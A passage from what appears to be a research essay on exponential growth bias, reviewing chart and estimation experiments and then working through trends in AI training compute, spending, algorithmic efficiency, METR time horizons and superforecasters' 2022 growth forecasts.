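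The students did worst when they had to compare two growth rates. They estimated how many cases the country could avoid in 30 days if hand-washing and social distancing reduced growth from the fast rate to the slow one. Fast growth leads to a million cases and slow growth to 13,000, so the correct answer is nearly a million. The median answers were 8,600 and 82,000.

These answers were too low even by the students' own estimates. Schonger and Sele compared each one with the difference between that student's separate estimates for fast and slow growth. Among students who answered the comparison question first, the answer was typically about 37% of that difference when they had daily rates and 14% when they had doubling times. Among those who had already estimated the two outcomes separately, the figures were 69% and 81%. Estimating both outcomes first apparently helps people judge the gap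 between them. Forecasters face the same kind of problem when they estimate how much a slowdown in AI progress would matter.

Most students knew about the bias but still guessed too low themselves. When Schonger and Sele showed them the fast-growth question again, 83% of those given daily growth rates and 91% of those given doubling times said that most other participants would have guessed too low. Schonger and Sele asked only about other people, so perhaps many students thought they were exceptions.

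### Asking for a date instead of a quantity

Students who estimated the time to a million cases did far better. Their median answer for fast growth was exactly right, whichever way Schonger and Sele stated the speed. When they stated it as a doubling time, the median answer for slow growth was also right.

Part of this improvement comes from the units. If cases double every three days, a person who underestimates the count by a factor of four is only two doublings, or six days, behind. The same error looks much smaller in days than in cases. The units can't be the whole explanation, because expressing an error in days does not change its direction, and the share of students who erred towards slow growth also fell, from 67% to 21% in the fast version with doubling times. However, the correct answer of 30 days is a round number that people can easily hit, whereas nobody was likely to guess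 997,376 cases exactly, and a student who answered 990,000 counted as biased.

The students' beliefs about one another were less accurate here. Two-thirds of those who estimated the time expected most others to show the well-known bias and give too long a time, but only 42% of students with daily rates and 21% with doubling times did so.

### Linear and logarithmic charts

The experiments gave conflicting results on whether logarithmic charts reduce the bias. Such charts ought to help because they show steady exponential growth as a straight line, and people extend straight lines well. On a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances represent equal factors rather than the equal amounts of a linear axis, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000.

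In the scatterplot experiment described above, Ciccione and colleagues found that people underestimated exponential growth less when the chart had a logarithmic axis, and also when it showed a clean curve instead of scattered points. On linear charts with scattered points, people guessed too low whether they named a number or pointed to a place on the chart, so the problem was not just a reluctance to name large numbers.

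Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, also got more accurate forecasts with logarithmic charts. They showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of outbreaks of five invented viruses and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. The average growth rates ranged from 31% to 38% a day. The vertical axis was linear or logarithmic, and ended at either 1,000, which suited the data, or 10,000, as it might if the chart also showed a country with a larger outbreak.

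For the slowest virus, people's estimates from logarithmic charts were close to correct, while those from linear charts were clearly too low. For the three fastest viruses, people did worst with a linear axis that ended at 10,000, on which early growth looks almost flat. However, Hutzler and colleagues made each virus slow down over time to imitate the real epidemic. They acknowledge that this made the task easier for people who tend to project too little growth, so the experiment doesn't show that people estimate accurately from a logarithmic chart when growth continues at a constant rate.

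Two American teams reached the opposite conclusion. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), Romano, Sotis and colleagues showed about 2,000 US residents the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either a linear or a logarithmic scale, and asked in which of two successive weeks deaths had risen more. *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), by the same team, reports that 84% answered correctly with the linear chart and 41% with the logarithmic one. The team's results imply that, on a similar question about an invented infection, about 92% were right with the linear chart and 10% with the logarithmic one.

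Participants also predicted the number of deaths one week later. The total was 39,014 at the time and rose to 54,256 over that week. People with the linear chart predicted 63,429 on average and people with the logarithmic chart predicted 71,250, so both groups overestimated the growth. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

In *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, Ryan and Evers (2021) asked 266 people to predict real case counts in four countries one to ten days ahead. Another 403 predicted cases in an invented country whose outbreak followed an exact exponential function. People shown logarithmic charts made larger errors in both experiments, but this evidence is weak. The differences were not significant in the tests specified in advance, only in a later analysis that limited the influence of extreme answers more strictly.

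Whichever chart they saw, people mostly guessed too low, with underestimates making up 77% of the predictions for real countries and 72% of those for the invented one. Some of this error probably came from misreading the current number rather than misjudging compounding. For the real countries, the average prediction was already 31,200 cases too low for the next day, compared with 45,635 too low for ten days ahead.

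### Why the chart studies disagree

In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) proposed that linear charts are better for reading past values and logarithmic charts for seeing where a trend is going. They tested this with 99 Lithuanian students of foreign languages or computer science, excluding four who finished too quickly. Each student saw invented case counts for a large outbreak in Spain, a similar but later one in the Czech Republic, and a smaller one in Finland.

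The results mostly supported them. Asked for the number of cases in Spain on a particular day, 86% chose correctly with the linear chart and 42% with the logarithmic one. Many of those who misread the logarithmic chart took the halfway point between 100 and 1,000 to be 500, when the best available answer was 300. But when students had to say whether Czech cases would grow like Spain's or like Finland's, 96% were right with the logarithmic chart and only 60% with the linear one.

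A numerical prediction requires both skills, since a person has to extend the line and then read off its height. The students estimated Czech cases on day 10, when the correct answer was 640. Those with the linear chart gave about 350 on average. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues report a difference between the two groups that implies an average of about 1,100 for those with the logarithmic chart. The linear group was too low by a factor of about 1.8 and the logarithmic group too high by a factor of about 1.7, so neither chart was clearly better for numerical predictions.

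The amount of growth over the forecast period may also matter. In the study by Romano and colleagues, deaths rose by only 39% in the week that people had to predict, and a straight line fits such a short period fairly well. In the study by Hutzler and colleagues, cases rose roughly tenfold between the last point on the chart and the target date, so extending a straight line on a linear chart would give a forecast that was far too low. A reader raised a related objection in a comment under the post by Romano's team, suggesting that logarithmic charts might do better over four weeks and noting that the one in the study had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000, where participants needed them. The team replied that it could not rule this out.

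The participants' preparation may also have mattered. Hutzler and colleagues explained both scales and pointed out their different ranges before the task began. Romano's team also gave an explanation, but kept its wording close to what newspapers used.

Studies also conflict on how charts affect opinions. Romano and colleagues report that people shown logarithmic charts were less worried about the health crisis, even though they predicted more deaths. They also report differences in support for closing businesses, but only after adjusting for other factors, including how well participants had understood the chart. Because the type of chart affects understanding, the unadjusted comparison is more reliable, and it shows no significant difference in support for closures. *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Ryan and Evers, reports that logarithmic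 charts made the virus seem less dangerous and reduced support for policies against it. By contrast, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* found no effect on Canadians' support for confinement.

### Teaching people to read the trend

Melnik-Leroy and colleagues also tried a short lesson, showing each student two slides about the type of chart they had been using. The slides for logarithmic charts explained that each main label was ten times the previous one and that the marks between labels were unevenly spaced. The slides for linear charts pointed out that outbreaks can differ in size and timing. The students then answered the same questions using charts with more labels and gridlines.

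Scores rose, but not equally for everyone. With the logarithmic chart, the share of computer science students who correctly read Spain's case count rose from 35% to 89%, while the share of language students rose only from 50% to 58%. With the linear chart, the share of correct answers about the future course of the Czech outbreak rose from 61% to 93% across both groups. The average estimate for day 10, for which the correct answer was 640, rose from 414 to 615 among computer science students and from 282 to 406 among language students.

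The two groups had not differed significantly before the lesson, so mathematical training seems to have helped people learn from the explanation more than it protected them from the error. But the experiment had no group that answered twice without seeing the slides, so some of the gain may have come from the clearer charts or from having a second try. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues suggest that the slides may have worked simply by making students look more carefully.

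Other attempts at teaching have had mixed results. Schonger and Sele count the warning by Lammers and colleagues, and a field experiment on compound interest in China, as partial successes. They also cite two financial studies, one of them by Levy and Tasoff, in which teaching had almost no effect. General awareness of the bias did little to help the Swiss students. The more successful remedies in the pandemic experiments gave people a procedure for the specific problem, such as doubling every three days, or information in a form they could double in their heads.

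### What carries over to forecasts of AI

Writers on AI usually state trends as doubling times and plot them on logarithmic charts. The Swiss results suggest that stating doubling times helps. Still, the median estimate from Swiss students who were given a doubling time was too low by a factor of four after ten doublings, and a quantity that doubles every seven months doubles ten times in less than six years. Writing down the value after each doubling is a simple precaution against this error.

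It is less clear that logarithmic charts help. They make it easy to see that AI progress has kept a steady pace, but readers may still have little sense of how much another step up the axis adds. The Lithuanian students who saw logarithmic charts guessed too high. If forecasters misread these charts in the same way, some of their predicted dates for AGI could be too early.

Questions about AGI usually ask for a date, the form in which the Swiss students did best. This weakens the argument that exponential growth bias must explain late dates for AGI, and suggests that the bias is more likely to appear when forecasters estimate a quantity, such as the compute used in a future training run. But the students knew both the growth rate and the threshold of one million cases, while AI forecasters have to decide which quantity matters and what level of it would amount to AGI. Some may also answer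 a question about dates by imagining what AI will be able to do in 2030 or 2040 and asking whether that would count as AGI, in which case they would be estimating a quantity.

The participants in these experiments were students, volunteers and paid online workers who were not selected for forecasting ability, and most answered quickly. The Swiss and German students were not supposed to use calculators, whereas the forecasters in the XPT and LEAP could calculate, look things up and take their time. Ryan and Evers found that people who scored higher on a ten-question numeracy test made smaller errors. In the invented outbreak, each extra point was associated with an error about 1,600 cases smaller, while a logarithmic chart made the error about 900 cases larger. Superforecasters would presumably do well on such a test, so the percentages from these studies probably overstate how often they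 make the error. Expertise does not fully protect people, though, as Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a study in which professional ecologists also interpreted graphs less accurately when the axes were logarithmic.

People sometimes expect too much growth. Most of the experiments specified how fast the disease would spread, but Romano and colleagues asked about a real epidemic that was slowing, and on average people predicted too many deaths. Ryan and Evers also used real data about a week later, and most people predicted too few cases. The results are hard to reconcile because the two teams asked about different quantities and a few very high answers can make an average misleading. They do show that people can err in either direction when the future of the trend is uncertain.

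The third experiment by Lammers and colleagues suggests a way to test whether people forecast different dates for AGI when the question is asked in a way that reduces the bias. Everyone on a panel would get the current value of an AI trend and its doubling time. Half would then estimate the trend's value at each intermediate date before everyone forecast when AGI will arrive.

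## Calculating what the trends in AI imply

A forecaster who works through the doublings one at a time still needs the right doubling time. Researchers have estimated doubling times for four quantities that matter in forecasts of AI: the compute used to train leading models, the money spent on training them, algorithmic efficiency and time horizons. Some of these estimates are much more certain than others.

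### Current rates

Training compute has the best-measured trend. The 5 November 2026 version of *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the compute used to train frontier (the most advanced) language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold annual growth is a doubling every 5.2 months. O'Neill and colleagues report a similar pace from 2010 to 2024, with a doubling every five to six months.

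The cost of training these models is growing 3.5-fold a year, according to the same dashboard, which gives no error range. *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) gives a slower rate for the largest models, about 2.8-fold a year. Over five years, the first rate multiplies spending by 525 and the second by 181, even though the annual rates look similar.

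Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than chips or spending because researchers have to infer it by comparing how much compute older and newer methods need for the same result. Epoch AI's dashboard names software efficiency as a driver of progress but lists no rate for it. The essay *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* puts the gain at more than threefold a year. O'Neill and colleagues say the smallest model that can solve a difficult technical challenge halves in size every three months, a 16-fold change in a year. That is much faster, but model size is only one of the factors that determine how much compute is needed, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The threefold figure is best treated as a working assumption.

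The latest estimate of the doubling time for time horizons is about 3.6 months, from METR's report of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In a January update, METR (2026) had found a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023, with a range of 107 to 161 days.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Uncertainty |
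|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 4× to 6× a year |
| Cost of training frontier models | 3.5× | 6.6 months | no range given |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3× | about 7.6 months | a rough estimate |
| Time horizon on METR's tasks | about 10× | 3.6 months | 3.5 to 5.3 months in the January estimate |

### How rates multiply

When trends act together, their growth factors multiply. If a company spends 3.5 times as much on training, and its chips do 1.49 times as much work per dollar, it gets 3.5 × 1.49, or 5.2 times as much compute. Those are Epoch AI's figures for yearly growth in cost and in chip performance per dollar. The product is close to the fivefold yearly growth in compute that Epoch measures directly, though the match may be partly luck, since the chip figure covers only the years since 2023.

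Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. It is the compute that the base year's methods would have needed to produce an equally good model. For example, if training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year and is 12⁵, or about 249,000, times as large after five years.

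There are several ways to get this wrong.

| Method | Growth in effective compute after five years |
|---|---|
| Multiply the rates, then compound: (4 × 3)⁵ | 248,832 |
| Add the rates, then compound: (4 + 3)⁵ | 16,807 |
| Extend each trend in a straight line, then multiply: 16 × 11 | 176 |
| Add the first year's combined gain of 11 five times: 1 + 55 | 56 |

The last two rows are plain examples of exponential growth bias. The second row is a different mistake. Someone who adds the rates understands compounding but combines the trends incorrectly, so their answer is too low by a factor of about 15.

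Doublings are easier to combine because you can add them. In five years, a quantity growing fourfold a year doubles 10 times and one growing threefold a year doubles about 7.9 times. The total is about 17.9 doublings, which again comes to a factor of about 249,000.

Small errors in the yearly rates compound too. If efficiency grows threefold a year and compute grows sixfold, the top of Epoch AI's interval, the two together grow about 1.9 million-fold in five years. If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency only twofold, they grow about 33,000-fold. The first total is nearly 60 times the second, and both assume that growth does not slow during the five years.

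It also helps to break a growth rate into its parts. Compute grows fivefold a year because developers use more chips, use better chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5) and that lengthening them further could stop being worthwhile around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute would grow by 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6 times a year. Over five years, it would grow by a factor of about 580 instead of 3,125.

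A 249,000-fold rise in effective compute does not make AI 249,000 times as capable. O'Neill and colleagues write that at a seven-month doubling time, AI systems will be more than 1,000 times as capable within six years. Their arithmetic is right, but the quantity that doubles is the length of task that a model completes with 80% success, and it isn't clear what it would mean for capability to double. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) came out in September 2024. Treating that rise as compound growth would make a forecast too high.

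### When the rate itself rises

METR's time horizons show how a correctly calculated exponential projection can still be far too low. In March 2025, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of around 50 minutes. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but noted that growth might have sped up in 2024. METR later revised its estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60 minutes, with a range of 32 to 106.

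A forecaster who started from one hour and applied the seven-month doubling time would have predicted a horizon of about 7 hours for November 2026, because the intervening 20 months contain just under three doublings. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours.

On the same trend, the horizon had been half an hour seven months before March 2025. A person who kept adding half an hour every seven months would have forecast 2.4 hours. Compounding triples that forecast, but the reported figure is 3.7 times the compounded forecast. Using the old growth rate therefore lowered the forecast by a slightly larger factor than assuming linear growth did.

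The table shows what other doubling times would have given, again starting from one hour in March 2025.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth per year | Projected horizon, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Models since 2019, as of March 2025 | 3.3× | 7 hours |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, original tasks | 4.6× | 13 hours |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, January 2026 tasks | 6.9× | 25 hours |
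| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 report | 10× | 47 hours |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, January 2026 tasks | 17× | 117 hours |

Only the first of these rates was available in March 2025. The last one, which METR calculated from the shortest stretch of data, overshoots by a factor of four, so always using the most recent growth rate is not safe either.

Some people noticed the faster pace as it happened. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's estimate for GPT-5 that month was 2 hours and 17 minutes, which would grow to about 24 hours by November 2026 if it doubled every 135 days. According to the same post, ryan_greenblatt had also seen reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an 8-hour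 horizon by August, but these overestimated the pace.

Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had to choose between the old and new rates in January 2026. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that by March this forecast felt much too conservative, because METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, which shows that a single noisy measurement can make a sound projection look wrong.

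### A changing set of tasks

The comparison between 7 and 27 hours is weaker because METR changed the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. METR had little choice, because measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the existing tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had already warned.

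In its January update, METR increased its number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some of the apparent speed-up since March 2025 may also come from the new tasks, but probably not all of it, since ryan_greenblatt had found faster growth on the original tasks.

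Individual horizons are also uncertain on any one set of tasks. In a March analysis, METR (2026) reports that the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. The human times are uncertain too, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and estimated the rest.

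Errors in the human task times affect the growth rate of METR's time horizons less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 would shift forecast dates by only a little over four months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would affect the growth rate.

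A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's time horizon was under 4 minutes in 2023, so models crossed this easier range during the period that METR used for its faster trend. That could have exaggerated the growth up to early 2025, but it can't explain the rise from 1 hour to 27 hours, which was entirely above that range.

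### Faster progress and narrower tasks

One reason for a rising rate is that AI can speed up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. They had built acceleration into their models, but it still surprised them. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

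If two years of progress happen in one, the yearly growth factor is squared rather than doubled, so a quantity that had been growing 12-fold a year would grow 144-fold.

However, a fast trend on one kind of task doesn't establish a fast trend on another. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The level of ability certainly differs between kinds of task. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

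*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the charts mislead even about AI research. Naam finds that 80%-success horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. A constant gap would delay when AI reaches a given level by a fixed amount, but slower growth makes the delay keep getting longer. His benchmark figures are converted from Epoch AI's index rather than measured directly by METR, and four months is a short time to measure growth over. Still, someone forecasting the automation of real research should put more weight on internal data like these than on a longer series about self-contained software tasks.

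### Scores with a ceiling

Many AI forecasts concern benchmark scores, which run from 0% to 100% and so cannot keep doubling. Forecasters often convert these scores into log-odds. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its odds are p/(1 − p), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a steady trend can continue on that scale while the score levels off near 100%.

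A score of 2% has odds of 2 to 98, and a score of 4% has odds of 4 to 96. Moving from 2% to 4% therefore multiplies the odds by 2.04 and adds 0.71 to the log-odds. The same increase in log-odds takes a model from 10% to about 18%, from 50% to 67%, or from 96% to 98%. Equal steps in log-odds change the score least near 0% and 100%, and most near 50%.

Suppose a model scores 2% one year and 4% the next, and the log-odds keep rising at this pace. The table compares the resulting forecast with two simpler ones.

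| Year | Equal steps in log-odds | Adding 2 points a year | Doubling the score every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| 3 | 15% | 8% | 16% |
| 4 | 26% | 10% | 32% |
| 5 | 42% | 12% | 64% |
| 6 | 60% | 14% | 128% |
| 8 | 86% | 18% | – |

The forecaster who adds percentage points expects 18% in year eight, when the model scores 86%. Doubling works well for the first few years and then gives a score above 100%, which is impossible. Adding points can also give too high a forecast. Someone who saw the score rise from 42% to 60% and added another 18 points a year would expect 96% in year eight.

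METR uses the same kind of curve to calculate its time horizons. It fits a model's probability of success against how long each task takes people, and the 50% horizon is where the curve crosses 50%. Unlike a test score, which has a ceiling, the horizon can keep growing as long as METR has hard enough tasks. Steady growth in the horizon therefore produces an S-shaped rise in scores on any fixed test. For instance, if each doubling of the horizon doubled the odds of success, a model's chance of completing a 16-hour task would be 6% with a one-hour horizon, 20% with a four-hour horizon, 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 64.

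Log-odds are unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. On a test with 100 questions, two lucky guesses could raise a score from 2% to 4%, which would look like a whole year's progress. At the upper end, some questions are faulty, and the best achievable score may be below 100%. The assumption of equal yearly steps would also fail if progress sped up, just as faster progress made the seven-month doubling time inaccurate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. A forecaster who waits for a long run of scores before trusting a trend may find that the test is already obsolete.

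### A procedure for making a projection

The calculation takes four steps. The example is a forecast of the compute used to train frontier language models four years from now.

1. Choose the quantity that the question is about. Training compute grows about fivefold a year, but the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold, so a forecast of one cannot borrow the rate of the other. If the quantity is a benchmark score, convert it to log-odds first.
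2. Find its rate, the period that the rate covers and the range of uncertainty. Check whether recent growth differs from the long-run average, and if it does, make the projection with both. For training compute, the doubling time is 5.2 months.
3. Count the doublings. Four years contain 48 ÷ 5.2, or 9.2 doublings, which multiply training compute by about 600. The ends of the 90% interval give 256 and 1,296.
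4. State separately how long the rate should last. Someone who expects two more years at the current pace and then two at half the pace would count 4.6 doublings plus 2.3, for growth of about 120-fold. They should report both 600 and 120, along with their reason for expecting the slowdown.

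## The growth rates behind superforecasters' 2022 forecasts

Participants in the XPT gave dated forecasts of three quantities that drive AI progress. We can therefore compare past trends with the growth rates implied by the forecasts of participants who gave late dates for advanced AI.

### From two forecasts to a growth rate

If a forecaster expects F₁ in one year and F₂ n years later, the implied growth in orders of magnitude (OOM, or factors of ten) a year is:

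g = log₁₀(F₂ / F₁) / n

The quantity then grows by a factor of 10^g a year and doubles every 0.301/g years. Dividing g by the same measure of the past trend gives β, the share of the true exponent that the forecast reflects. The division has to use exponents rather than percentages. For example, if the past trend is growth of 100% a year, a forecast of 10% a year has a β of 0.14, whereas dividing the percentages would give 0.10.

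Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* calculates doubling times from the median forecasts of the 31 or 32 superforecasters who answered each of three questions. The first two asked for compute spending on the largest AI experiment and the lowest price of a fixed amount of computing power by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. The third asked how much training efficiency would have improved by the end of 2024 and 2030, measured by the compute needed to match AlexNet (a 2012 image classifier) on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs.

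| Quantity | Superforecasters' medians | Implied growth per year | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest AI experiment | $35 million in 2024, about $100 million in 2030, about $300 million in 2050 | 9% (2024–2050) | 8.4 years |
| Computing per dollar | about 80 times as much in 2050 as in 2024 | 18% | 4.1 years |
| Training efficiency on ImageNet | about 13 times as high in 2030 as in 2024 | 54% | 1.6 years |

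The $300 million follows from the 2024 median and the doubling time. The 2030 figure is less exact because it comes from a range. In a 2023 essay, Cotra wrote that superforecasters and experts both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost around $100–180 million. The table uses the lower end for superforecasters because their 2024 median was lower than the experts'.

Compute is spending multiplied by computing per dollar, so these medians imply that the compute used in the largest experiment would grow about 1.4-fold a year until 2030. Epoch AI has measured fivefold annual growth in the training compute of frontier language models since 2020.

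### Spending on the largest experiment

In May 2023 Epoch AI released the Direct Approach, an interactive model that extrapolates trends in spending, hardware and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) compares the model's default assumptions with the XPT forecasts.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
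|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending per year | 6.4% to 11% | 5.7% to 19.5% | 34% to 91.4% |
| β for spending, against Epoch AI's range | 0.16 to 0.21 | 0.19 to 0.27 | – |
| Efficiency gain, OOM per year | 0.09 to 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.23 | 0.21 to 0.65, or 0.35 to 0.75 |
| β for efficiency, against the trend forecasters were shown | 0.4 to 0.85 | 0.64 to 0.98 | – |

For spending, the superforecasters' β is close to the roughly 0.2 that Wagenaar and Sagaria found when students extended rows of numbers. But β depends on how the ranges are paired. The table pairs the low end of the forecasts with the low end of Epoch AI's range, and the high end with the high end. Pairing opposite ends gives a β anywhere from 0.10 to 0.36.

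The choice of trend matters even more. Epoch AI researcher Ben Cottier estimated that the cost of the final training run grew by 0.49 OOM a year, or about threefold, from 2009 to 2022. That is well above the annual growth of 34% to 91% that Epoch AI assumed for the future. The superforecasters' median has a β of only 0.07 when measured against this historical rate.

Forecasters gave five percentiles for each date. To build the ranges, Hadshar connected the group's median 5th percentile in 2024 to its median 5th percentile in 2050, then did the same with the 95th. Ranges built this way don't reflect the view of a forecaster who thought spending might start low and then rise steeply. This makes little difference here, because even a path from the low forecast for 2024 ($10 million) to the high forecast for 2050 (about $1 billion) rises by only about 20% a year. The typical superforecaster saw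 only a 5% chance that the largest experiment of 2050 would cost more than that high forecast.

Experts' spending forecasts were also far below Epoch AI's. Their median for 2024 was $60 million, and the top of their range for growth, 19.5% a year, was well below the bottom of Epoch AI's. If exponential growth bias produced the superforecasters' spending forecasts, it probably affected the experts too, so these forecasts are poor evidence that superforecasters gave later AGI dates because they alone misjudged compounding. Still, growth in spending accounted for more of the delay in AGI dates than any other input when Hadshar put the XPT forecasts into Epoch AI's model.

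The experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and fell after discussion, while the superforecasters' rose slightly, according to a commenter under Cotra's essay who had looked at the XPT report. Intuition alone doesn't easily explain this, because a perceptual error should be strongest in a person's first guess, and the experts' first guesses were better than their later ones. Something in the discussion lowered their forecasts, whether an argument, a wrong fact or deference to people with good forecasting records. Another commenter suspected groupthink among the superforecasters.

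### A slowdown or a straight line

The spending medians look different when split into shorter periods. Some participants believed that the largest training runs in 2022 cost about $10 million. The path below starts from that figure.

| Period | Spending | Growth per year | β, against 34% to 91% a year | Dollars added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to end of 2024 | $10 million to $35 million | 78% | 0.9 to 2.0 | $11.5 million |
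| 2024 to 2030 | $35 million to $100 million | 19% | 0.3 to 0.6 | $10.8 million |
| 2030 to 2050 | $100 million to $300 million | 6% | 0.1 to 0.2 | $10 million |

The growth rates look like trend damping. Spending rises quickly for two years, at a pace within Epoch AI's range, and then more and more slowly, as it might if forecasters expected budgets or data to run short. But the last column, which shows almost the same number of dollars added every year for 28 years, looks like typical exponential growth bias. Both descriptions fit the same numbers, so β can't be used to distinguish between them.

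The straight line may be partly an accident, because the 2030 figure is approximate, only some participants held the $10 million belief, and the medians for different dates can come from different people. Still, the pattern counts against the Wagenaar–Sagaria model, in which each person has a single β that applies however far ahead they forecast. Here β falls steeply as the forecasts reach further ahead.

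Another reason not to treat a β of 1 as the correct answer is that any sensible forecaster using the faster growth rate, 91.4% a year, had to expect it to fall before 2050. From $35 million in 2024, that rate would bring the cost of the largest experiment to about $750 trillion in 2050, several times the output of the present world economy. Growth of 34% a year would bring it to about $70 billion.

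Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, which estimates the compute that transformative AI would need partly from the human brain, also includes a slowdown in spending growth, but explicitly and at a level she calculated. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. She projected about $100 billion in 2040, a doubling every two years, based on the cash and borrowing power of large technology companies. After that, spending would reach a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP and grow only as fast as that economy.

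### Training efficiency

The superforecasters' efficiency forecasts stayed much closer to the trend they knew. Hadshar quotes Cotra, who traces that trend to a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet. The best one needed about 44 times less, which over seven years is a gain of 0.235 OOM a year, or 72% annual growth.

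The superforecasters' median of 0.19 OOM a year has a β of 0.80 against this trend, far higher than that of the typical person in Wagenaar's experiments, even though efficiency was growing quickly. If the superforecasters were generally unable to handle compounding, it should have shown up here as well. However, this question covered only six years, compared with 26 for the spending question, so there was less time for either a mistake or an expected slowdown to accumulate.

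The same forecasts look much worse against Epoch AI's figures. Hadshar's post gives Epoch AI's range as 0.21 to 0.65 OOM a year in one place and 0.35 to 0.75 in another. The second matches the range that Erdil and Besiroglu reported for computer vision in December 2022, with a central estimate of 0.4. The superforecasters' median has a β of 0.47 when measured against that central estimate. But the estimate came out after the tournament had closed, and a forecaster who perfectly extended the earlier 44-fold trend would have scored only 0.59.

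Hadshar states that neither group's range overlaps with Epoch AI's. That is true of the printed Epoch AI range that starts at 0.35, but the experts' upper figure of 0.23 falls just inside the one that starts at 0.21. The quantities also differ, because XPT participants forecast progress on one narrow image task, whereas Epoch AI's input covers algorithms for language as well as vision.

### Teams that did the arithmetic

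The teams' written rationales are the best available evidence of how participants reached these numbers. One team calculated that, by pure extrapolation, 44-fold progress in efficiency over seven years implies a further factor of 8.7 over four years and 222 over ten, giving totals of 382 for 2024 and 9,768 for 2030. The compounding is correct, since 44^(4/7) is about 8.7 and 44^(10/7) is about 222.

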